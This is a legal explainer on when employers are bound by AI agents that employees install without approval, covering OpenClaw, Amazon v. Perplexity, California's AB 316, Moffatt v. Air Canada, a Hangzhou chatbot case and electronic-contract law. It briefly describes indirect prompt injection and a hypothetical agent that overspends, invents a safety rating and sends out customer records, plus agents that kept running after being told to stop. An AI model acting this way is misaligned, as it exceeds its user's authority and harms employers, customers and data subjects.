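# When an AI Agent That an Employee Installed Without Approval Binds the Employer

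## Employee-installed AI agents and the rules that could bind an employer

An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or changing files, toward a goal its user has set. Some employees connect one to their work mailbox, calendar or customer database without asking anyone. An employee-installed agent is an AI agent that an employee sets up for work without the organization's approval, whereas an approved deployment is an AI system that the organization chose to put into use.

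IT departments have long called software that staff use without permission "shadow IT", but the legal problem of employee-installed AI agents is newer. Such an agent can place an order, tell a customer something untrue or move personal data to another company's servers. A third party, meaning someone outside the organization, may then want the organization to perform the contract or pay for the damage. Whether it must do so depends on contract law, tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence) and data-protection law. Judges and legislators developed most of these rules with human staff, or software the employer had chosen, in mind.

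### How the software comes to act as the employee

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a working definition of an AI agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools for carrying out those actions, such as a command line, a web browser or access to the file system. The user states a goal, the model proposes a step, a tool executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. A chatbot, by contrast, produces text and waits for the next question. A commercial coding assistant fits the definition, as does a homemade script of a few dozen lines, which has no installer and so never appears on the IT department's list of installed products.

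The AI agent doesn't need its own account to run that loop. The employee signs in, or hands over a password or access key, and the agent then works with whatever permissions the employee has. Its actions appear to be the employee's, both to outsiders and in the company's own records. The mail server records a message from the employee's address, and the supplier's order desk receives a purchase order with the employee's name at the bottom. Network monitoring is little help to the employer because, as Canale and Soulis point out, it shows an encrypted connection to some remote service but not which program on the laptop opened it.

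An employee's account may permit actions that the employee has no legal authority to take. That authority depends on what the organization has told the employee, or led others to believe, about the employee's power to act for it. A junior employee with an e-mail account, for example, can send an order for any amount. This normally does little harm, because the employee knows the spending limit and keeps to it. An AI agent gets access to the account automatically, but it gets the spending limit only if somebody enters it, and even then the agent may not follow it.

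### OpenClaw and the Dutch warning

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, brought the issue to regulators' attention in early 2026. It came out in November 2025 and was previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot, according to Krebs on Security (2026). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, making it the sixth most-starred project there. Starring a project is like bookmarking it, so stars don't count installations. The project claimed more than three million users in April, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). Neither number separates home users from workplace users.

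OpenClaw can work across local files, e-mail, calendars, web services and other user accounts, but it needs the user's credentials to do so. *MATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers could exploit AI agents, models a realistic set-up in which a developer who runs a small online booking business gives OpenClaw instructions through the messaging app Telegram. A plug-in lets OpenClaw read and answer customers' support e-mails on the developer's behalf. Because the developer is the business, no one else needs to approve this. If an employee of a larger company connected the same plug-in to their work mailbox without approval, the legal position would be quite different, even though customers would notice no change.

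Users also tend to decide only once what the software can access. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), an analysis of posts by OpenClaw users, found that users chose at installation, rather than during a task, which files, credentials and networks it could reach. One user who was considering it for a business wrote of being scared to give it access to company data. So when an AI agent does something its user would have refused to do, the user may have last made a real decision about its access weeks earlier.

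On 12 February 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned users and organizations not to run OpenClaw or similar AI agents on systems that hold privacy-sensitive or confidential data. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that users give the software full access to their computer and programs, that it then acts without asking for consent to each step, and that about a fifth of the available plug-ins appeared to contain malware. Attackers could also hide commands in an ordinary-looking website or e-mail to make the agent follow their instructions instead of its user's, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. The authority added that organizations and users remain responsible for complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, whether or not the software is open source. Hong Kong's privacy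 commissioner published a statement on the same kind of risk, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong shared it with its members in *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*.

These are mostly warnings about break-ins and leaks. They offer less on cases where nobody attacks anything and the AI agent gets its task wrong. The Dutch parliament came closer to that case in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (2026), which records a question to the government about whether AI systems should make purchases and enter contracts on users' behalf. State Secretary Aerdts answered on 29 April that it depends on the setting, and that it has to be clear who is responsible for what the system does. The answers also list unclear responsibility among the risks of AI assistants, but they do not identify who is responsible.

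No one outside the security industry seems to have counted how many employees have installed an AI agent without permission. The nearest independent figure comes from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Academics at the school ran the survey with the consultancy KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. The figure covers AI tools of every kind, however, and the survey closed about ten months before OpenClaw existed.

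For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water infrastructure between December 2025 and April 2026. Unapproved use of chatbots was common at all but one of the operators, but nobody reported an unapproved AI agent. This is some evidence against claims that such agents are widespread, though these businesses are tightly regulated and managers can only report what they have noticed. Agents can be hard to detect even with a tool built for the purpose. When Canale and Soulis tested their own detector, a single scan had about a one-in-three chance of catching an agent that ran only intermittently.

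### The purchasing example

In a hypothetical case, a clerk has permission to order parts for a company, up to $10,000. Company policy forbids employees to install AI agents, but the clerk installs one anyway and lets it work through the clerk's own accounts. The agent then orders $86,000 of parts from a supplier, gives a customer a false safety rating for a product, and sends 3,000 customer records to an outside service.

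Does the company owe the supplier $86,000, $10,000, or nothing? If the customer relies on the rating and someone is hurt, who pays? Does it matter to the 3,000 people in the database that the company had banned the software that sent their records away?

### From the software to the employee

To hold the company responsible for the AI agent's act, a claimant must show that the act counts as the clerk's and that the company is bound by, or liable for, what the clerk did. Attribution is the legal term for treating an act as the act of a particular person or organization. If the company approved the agent, the company is itself the user, so the claimant can attribute the agent's act directly to the company. If the clerk installed it without approval, the claimant has to go through the clerk, who was breaking the rules.

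A legal agent is a person or company that has agreed to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An AI agent is not a legal agent, according to Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter (in effect the lead drafter) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 statement of US agency law. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews DeMott's argument that agency is a consensual relationship between two persons. The legal agent owes duties to the principal and can be liable for losses, which presupposes assets to pay with. Software has no legal personality and no assets, so DeMott classes the AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user." Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, start from the technology and similarly conclude that an agency relationship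 needs the agreement of both sides, which current AI agents cannot genuinely give.

If the AI agent is a tool, its acts are most naturally treated as those of whoever uses it. US law has been moving toward this view. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has treated the person who directs an AI agent as the one who accesses a password-protected website, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). A California statute in force since 1 January 2026, AB 316, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The clerk has plainly used the AI agent, but it is much less obvious whether a company that banned it has also "used" it. The fact that no human read the order before it went out doesn't help the employer either, because the Uniform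 Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, allows software to form a contract without human awareness. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides on the law of AI agents, makes the same point.

In *Capconvert v. Brown*, decided on 28 July 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California considered a defendant's argument that his software was responsible, not him. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), Capconvert, a marketing agency, had sued a former employee, Benjamin Brown, over trade secrets and obtained a temporary restraining order. Brown's AI agents kept using Capconvert's data. Brown said he had told the software to stop working and disable its scheduled jobs, and that the remaining activity was a background process. The judge found that the distinction between Brown's own conduct and that of his AI agents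 "rings hollow."

This decision is narrow. The order expressly prohibited Brown from using bots built with Capconvert's information, so the judge was enforcing its wording, not announcing a general theory of attribution. Brown was also answering for himself and his own new company. Still, an instruction to stop did not excuse him, and a clerk who argues that the AI agent went beyond its instructions would probably not fare much better.

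### From the employee to the organization

Even if the $86,000 order counts as the clerk's order, the company has not yet agreed to anything. Four doctrines can still bind the company. The first three come from agency law and apply mostly in contract cases. In all three, the legal agent is the clerk, not the software.

Actual authority is the power to bind the principal that comes from what the principal has told or shown the legal agent. It may be express, like the clerk's $10,000 limit, or implied by things such as a habit the principal has tolerated or the nature of the job. For an employee-installed AI agent, the hard question is whether authority to order parts includes authority to order them by means the company has forbidden.

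Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone is authorized to act for a principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. A limit that the company never disclosed to its suppliers may therefore not protect it. Mik doubts that the doctrine suits AI agents, because it presupposes that the third party perceives two parties, and a customer dealing with a retailer's shopping bot may perceive only the retailer. This objection is weaker for an employee-installed agent, because the supplier perceives both the clerk and the company, even though it doesn't notice that software is writing the clerk's e-mails.

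A principal ratifies an unauthorized act by accepting it afterward, and is then bound as if it had authorized the act. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in an overview of liability for AI agents, says this typically happens when a principal knowingly accepts the act's benefits. A company that learns what happened and keeps the parts therefore risks being bound.

Under the tort rule of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's wrong, even if the employer was not at fault, when the wrong falls within the scope of employment. That scope covers conduct connected closely enough with the job. Liability for the false safety rating depends in large part on whether the clerk who answered a customer with a forbidden tool was doing the job badly or acting outside it.

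### Duties that the organization owes directly

Some claims rest on what the company itself did or failed to do, so the clerk's act need not count as the company's. Gabison and Xian distinguish vicarious liability from two wrongs that a principal can itself commit. Negligent hiring is a failure to take reasonable care in choosing someone for the work, and negligent supervision is a failure to take reasonable care in monitoring them. They have in mind a principal who picks an AI agent and delegates tasks to it. A company whose employee installed the agent on its machines never picked the software, so a claimant would have to argue that the company supervised its staff or its systems too loosely.

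For such a claim, the company's ban on AI agents helps to show that the clerk had no actual authority to use one. But it also shows that the company foresaw the danger, and a claimant will ask what the company did about it beyond writing a policy. The more evidence there is that employees ignore such policies, the harder it is for the company to argue that nobody could have expected the clerk to ignore the ban.

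Data-protection law also imposes direct duties. In Europe they fall chiefly on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. For a customer database, that is usually the company. The 3,000 people whose records the AI agent sent outside the company may be able to complain that the company failed to secure their data, without first proving that the clerk was acting for the company at the time.

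### The missing ruling

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a contract made by an employee-installed agent binds the employer. Before the Ninth Circuit's decision, Frankfurt Kurnit said that even the broader question of who is responsible for an AI agent's actions was unsettled in American law. The lack of rulings probably stems partly from OpenClaw being barely a year old and commercial lawsuits being slow. Some disputes will also never reach a judge, because a supplier who wants to keep a customer can take the parts back.

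A lawyer advising the company today therefore has to argue by analogy. Some decisions involve employees who exceeded their authority or broke the rules, but in those a person chose the words or performed the act. Others involve software that gave customers wrong information, but in those the company itself had made the software available to customers.

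## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose act is it when software acts?

In *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, a dispute about online shopping, a federal appeals court had to decide who legally acts when an AI agent does something on a website at a person's request. The case involves no employer, but the supplier in the purchasing example faces the same question at the start of its claim, because it must show that the $86,000 order counts as the clerk's.

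### From the lawsuit to the refused rehearing

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to shop on Amazon, it works inside the user's password-protected account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon also wanted Comet to announce the Assistant in its user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself, so that Amazon could block it. Perplexity declined. Amazon's complaint alleged that Comet used Google Chrome's string instead, according to HaystackID, an electronic evidence company.

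Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 in the federal trial court for Northern California under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California statute. The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally and without authorization, and lets a victim with at least $5,000 of losses in a year sue. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. It barred Perplexity's AI agents from the protected parts of Amazon's store and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had gathered there. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Judge Chesney thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted.

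The ban never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold later in March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports, and a unanimous three-judge panel vacated it on 4 August. The panel also sent Amazon's underlying claims back to the trial court. Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the appeal, arguing that the panel had used the wrong standard of review and that such a ruling should not dominate an area with so little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

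### Why the user "accessed" Amazon

When a user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site, and the browser on the user's computer carries them out. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) reproduces the opinion's description of these steps. Amazon's servers therefore exchange data with the user's browser and never directly with Perplexity.

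Amazon argued that the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper and that Perplexity's servers direct it, which would make the access Perplexity's. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, arguing that when someone visits Amazon with Safari, Apple has not visited Amazon (PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* quotes the filing).

Judge Milan Smith, writing for the panel, began with the Supreme Court's holding in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that "access" means entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person. That ruled out the Assistant, which the panel called "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The panel concluded that the user entered Amazon's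 computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but in the panel's view that did not amount to entering the computers.

The panel had to address its own court's decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Judge Chesney had followed. Power, a rival social network, had gone into Facebook accounts with their holders' consent, and the court held that it needed Facebook's consent too. The panel answered that the earlier judges had assumed Power was the one accessing Facebook and had focused their analysis on authorization. It also considered a case about a browser extension that only collected data Meta had already sent to users. The panel accepted that the Assistant does more than that, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?*. The Assistant clicks through a shop and places orders, and the court still treated it as the user's tool,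 so the ruling does not depend on the software being passive.

Because the CFAA carries criminal penalties, the panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The panel feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution as conspirators or accomplices for having the Assistant shop for them.

### How far the ruling reaches

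At this early stage, the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, and it based that decision only on the meaning of "access" in the two anti-hacking statutes. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The panel left tort claims open and, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization. It also noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service against its own customers.

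The result also depends on how Comet works. Some AI agents run on a virtual computer at the developer's end, so the website deals with the developer's machines. According to Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the panel left open whether, on different facts, a developer's control over an AI agent could count as entry. OpenClaw is closer to Comet in this respect because it runs on the user's own computer. The ruling would be harder to apply to a clerk who signs up for a service that runs entirely in the cloud.

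A bigger gap for an employer is that Comet's users were shopping for themselves, so the court had to choose only between a user and a software developer. In the purchasing example, the clerk's AI agent is using a company's accounts and money, and the opinion doesn't address anyone in the company's position. The ruling therefore helps the supplier attribute the AI agent's act to the clerk, but not to the company.

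Even that help is weaker for a contract than for a computer-access claim. A Comet user who sends the Assistant to Amazon has asked for the visit that the court attributed to the user. The clerk may have asked for parts, but probably not for $86,000 worth. The panel, which stressed that the Assistant relies on the user's direction, did not have to consider an AI agent that went beyond what its user wanted. Lenity doesn't carry over either, since a supplier's suit for the price carries no criminal penalty.

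The facts of *Van Buren* are closer to the workplace. A police sergeant took money to run a license-plate search in a database he was entitled to use, although department policy forbade searches for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Wu draws on the case to argue that a person who may enter a system does not lose that permission by choosing the wrong software. If that is right, a clerk who connects a forbidden AI agent to a database the clerk may use has broken company policy but has not hacked the database. It would then be harder for the company to argue that the AI agent was an intruder for whose acts the company is not responsible. But the Supreme Court left open which kinds of restriction count as a barrier to entry, so courts might treat a technical block on AI agents differently from a written ban.

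### Instrument or subagent

The panel's word "tool" matches DeMott's classification of the AI agent as an instrumentality. Section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency takes the same view. Under that section, a person must have the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, and programs are, in the phrase Wu quotes, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The comment to the section adds that a malfunction does not change this, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. The user is in the same legal position as someone whose other equipment has malfunctioned.

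If the AI agent is an instrument, the $86,000 order is the clerk's, just as if a faulty spreadsheet had put the wrong quantity on the form. The company's ban is then a rule about which equipment the clerk may use. Whether the order binds the company depends on the clerk's authority to make contracts, and the $10,000 limit is likely to matter more to that authority than the ban.

The company would do better to compare the software to a friend outside the company who ordered the parts after the clerk gave them the password. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a legal agent may appoint a subagent, a person who does part of the principal's work, only with actual or apparent authority to do so. When the appointment is proper, the subagent's acts can bind the principal, and the appointing legal agent is responsible to the principal for them. The clerk's friend was not properly appointed, so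 the company could argue that nobody with power to act for it had placed the order.

The company could make the same argument about the AI agent if a court is willing to treat the agent like the friend. The ban shows that the clerk had no actual authority to delegate the ordering. For the clerk to have apparent authority to delegate, the supplier would have to believe, because of something the company had said or done, that the clerk could do so. A supplier who thinks the clerk wrote the e-mail has no belief about delegation. Unless the company ratified the order, the supplier might be able to pursue only the clerk. The supplier would reply that, as far as it could tell, it was dealing with the clerk, and that the clerk's own apparent authority should be enough to bind the company.

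The comparison has some merit because an AI agent, unlike a spreadsheet, can choose a supplier. The Restatement dates from 2006, and "malfunction" is an awkward word for an AI agent that ran as designed and made a bad choice. Agency law has also traditionally let a legal agent delegate mechanical tasks more freely than tasks that call for judgment. An AI agent that copies the clerk's figures into a form is doing a mechanical task, but one that decides how many parts to buy is doing what would count as using discretion if a human assistant did it.

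But the comparison fails on the wording of section 3.15, because a subagent has to be a person. It is also hard to see why a court would want the resulting rule. If two e-mails with the same text left the same address, the company would be bound by the one the clerk typed but not by the one software wrote, even though the supplier could not tell them apart. The company would also be less likely to be bound the less the clerk supervised the AI agent, because the agent would then look more like an independent helper.

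Wu gets around the problem of personhood by arguing that the company that provides the code, unlike the code itself, can hold or exceed delegated authority. Because that company is a legal person, it could in principle be a subagent. But a subagent has to agree to act for the principal, and a provider that sold the clerk an ordinary subscription may never have heard of the clerk's employer. Wu's own test is whose errand the AI agent was running. He proposes it for computer access, not contracts, but in the purchasing example it would probably point to the clerk, who asked the agent for parts and got too many.

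The instrument view is stronger under current American law. A company that relied only on the subagent argument would probably lose, so it would need a defense based on the limits of the clerk's authority or job.

### California's AB 316

California has settled part of this question by statute for some lawsuits. AB 316, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, bars the defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). An analysis prepared for the California Legislature gives the example of an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient or writes something defamatory, and a defendant who might argue that the system's independence absolves them. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and the California Federation of Labor Unions supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

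The statute removes one defense, but the plaintiff still has to prove an ordinary claim, such as negligence. The defendant keeps every other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The defendant can also argue comparative fault, meaning that other people share the blame and should bear part of the damages.

Suppose a customer in California relies on the false safety rating, is injured and sues the clerk. Because the clerk used the AI agent, the clerk cannot defend the case by arguing that the agent invented the rating on its own. The clerk can still dispute causation by arguing that the customer would have had the same accident with a correct rating, or argue that nobody would expect software set up to order parts to start answering safety questions. The clerk may also blame the developer for a defective product, or the customer for ignoring a warning on the box. The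 statute refers to the fault of "any other person or entity", so presumably the clerk cannot shift part of the blame to the AI agent.

Foreseeability could let back in some of the forbidden argument that the AI agent "acted on its own", because claiming that nobody could have predicted what it would do is similar. But foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person in the clerk's place should have expected. Someone who gives an AI agent a mailbox full of customer questions will struggle to claim they were surprised when it answered one.

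It remains unclear whether a company that banned the software has "used" it, as AB 316 requires, but this may matter less than it appears to. If the customer sues the company under vicarious liability, the claim rests on the clerk's wrong, and the clerk plainly did use the AI agent. Since the clerk could not escape liability by blaming the software, the company would gain little from being free to blame it. The company has better arguments that the statute doesn't affect, above all that the clerk was acting outside the scope of employment. AB 316 is also of little use to the supplier, whose complaint is about an unpaid bill, because the company would dispute the clerk's authority rather than blame the software.

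### The FTC chairman's remarks

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, also treats AI agents as tools. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing them as if they were people, because companies could use such language to avoid responsibility. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reported the remarks as a warning to businesses that use AI agents. Ferguson wanted the FTC to enforce existing laws and did not ask for new ones.

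He had used similar reasoning in favor of a developer in 2024, when, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's decision to penalize Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose tool should not be held responsible merely because others might misuse it. The FTC later withdrew the order under his chairmanship. Together, the two positions place much of the responsibility on whoever gives the tool its instructions.

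His remarks are not binding on any court, and they fit an approved deployment better than an employee-installed agent. When a company sets up its own AI agent, the "someone" who tells the tool what to do is the company. In the purchasing example, that "someone" is the clerk, and the company had told its staff not to use such tools.

To rely on that difference, the company would need to prove who gave the instruction. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that businesses will need logs of who authorized a task and what permissions and limits applied to the software. A company cannot keep such logs for software it doesn't know about. HaystackID notes that when an employee uses an AI agent through a personal account, the records sit on an outside provider's systems and the employer has no right to export them. The company might have to ask the clerk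 for the records, or subpoena the provider before it deletes them.

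## Air Canada's chatbot: when a program's statement counts as the company's

In the purchasing example, the clerk's AI agent also gives a customer a false safety rating. The customer's complaint is about a statement rather than an order, and the customer needs to show that the company is responsible for that statement. The best-known ruling on a false statement by software is a small-claims decision about two airline tickets.

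### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that passengers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot was wrong. Its reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after the trip.

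Moffatt paid full price for both flights and applied for the discount within the 90 days. Air Canada would not pay. One of its representatives admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had given "misleading words", but pointed out that the reply had linked to the correct page.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission." He considered the chatbot part of the website and Air Canada responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

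Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fare Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

### A duty of care, not a power to make promises

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. He found the reliance reasonable because a customer has no reason to think one part of a company's website is less accurate than another. He also found that Air Canada had been careless. The airline had told him nothing about what kind of chatbot it used, and a company that could produce records of careful testing might have done better.

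Rivers did not ask whether the chatbot had apparent authority to offer a refund, or whether Moffatt had accepted an offer. Those questions matter because a company bound by a promise must keep it however careful it was, while negligence requires a lack of care. Negligence damages are meant to put the claimant where they would have been without the false statement, while contract damages are meant to put them where they would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Moffatt received roughly what a kept promise would have been worth, but only because Rivers used the bereavement fare to calculate damages.

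Some lawyers would prefer to use contract law. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that apparent authority should bind companies to their chatbots' promises, because the company chooses the software, puts its brand on it and can monitor it, while a customer cannot tell which promises are authorized. In Hinojosa's opening example, however, a customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner canceled the order and refunded the deposit. After needing an hour to get the discount, the customer would struggle to show a reasonable belief that the business had approved it, so apparent authority may not cover such a promise.

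*Moffatt* is also weak authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. A Munich court has since taken a similar approach to a much larger defendant. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports the court's June 2026 ruling that Google can be directly liable for incorrect AI summaries in its search results because they are Google's own content, not mere links.

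### The Hangzhou chatbot's offer of compensation

The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in December 2025, in a case where the chatbot had offered money. A user named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and the reply described a campus that does not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the error and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong. After Liang supplied the university's own admissions information, the chatbot generated a correction and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, so Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

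The court announced the result on its official WeChat account, but the judgment was not public in February 2026, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 reports the court's reasoning on the offer in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026). The court had to decide whether the offer was the provider's "declaration of intent", a statement by which a person makes a legal commitment.

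The court held that it was not, for four reasons:

- An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot act as the provider's messenger, agent or representative.
- The provider had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate a promise of its own.
- Neither general social attitudes nor business custom gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the provider had ever indicated a willingness to be bound by what the model generated.

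Liang's negligence claim also failed. The provider had warned users about accuracy on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents before it answers. Liang offered no evidence of a loss, and the court found that the nonexistent campus had not materially affected any decision about where to apply. Neither side appealed.

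The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares from people about to buy a ticket. The Hangzhou provider offered a general text generator, and Liang had asked it about a university the provider didn't run. Moffatt had also lost money. The offer of compensation is harder to reconcile, because it concerned the provider's own money and appeared in its own app. Hinojosa's approach would give the offer more weight than the Hangzhou court did.

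### Orders that no person reviews

The supplier in the purchasing example needs a contract to claim the price of the parts, whereas Moffatt could recover damages without one. The main American statute on contracts made by software is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its drafters wanted to remove obstacles to electronic commerce and left general contract law unchanged.

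Section 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. Despite its name, it is not a legal agent. The drafters' official comment classes it as a tool and makes "the employer of a tool" responsible for the results. "Employer" here means whoever uses the tool, so the comment doesn't settle who is responsible for software that an employee installed. The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset instructions. They foresaw that later programs might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

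Section 14 lets software form contracts without human awareness. It covers deals between two electronic agents and deals between an electronic agent and a person, such as an employee at a supplier's order desk. The drafters explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders from a supplier when incoming data fall within preset limits.

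Section 9 addresses whose contract it is. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was "the act of the person", and the Act defines a person to include a corporation. The comment gives three examples of a purchase order that is attributable to a person: the person types their own name on it, an employee types the person's name "pursuant to authority", or the person's computer, programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory information, issues the order.

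The clerk's $86,000 order doesn't quite fit any of these. It resembles the employee's order, except that the clerk had no actual authority to spend that much. It also resembles the inventory computer's order, except that the company never set up the program and had forbidden it. The supplier could argue that the company is the user, because the AI agent worked through the company's accounts and did the company's purchasing. The company would reply that the clerk is the user.

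The supplier's argument has some merit, because a corporation can only use a tool through people. But whether the clerk's use counts as the company's normally depends on the clerk's authority, which the supplier was trying to avoid having to prove. The Act doesn't solve this problem, because section 9 leaves the existing rules of attribution unchanged, as the drafters say in their comment.

Section 9 allows the supplier to rely on security procedures, such as a correct password, as evidence. That evidence could defeat a claim that a hacker sent the order, but it would not prove the clerk's authority. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, similarly distinguishes proof that a linked account acted from proof that its owner intended the particular transaction. Patel expects courts to decide many disputes about AI agents on identity and authority before they reach the details of how the contract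 was formed.

The Act offers the company little help with errors. Section 10 lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent escape the transaction, on conditions that include giving prompt notice and returning the goods. It does not cover the program's errors, for which the parties must rely on any checking procedure they had agreed to use or on the general law of mistake.

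### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, is the leading judgment on mistake in contracts made by software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of its own orders, so the program could no longer read prices on other exchanges. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of two traders who had borrowed to trade, buying ether for them at the best available price.

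That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. A director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether if the exchange supplied too few orders to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times that rate, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

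A majority of four judges held Quoine liable for breach of contract, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The trades were valid contracts, although nobody on either side knew about them when the programs made them. Quoine argued that the two traders were mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of it. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side behaved unconscionably and should have known of the mistake.

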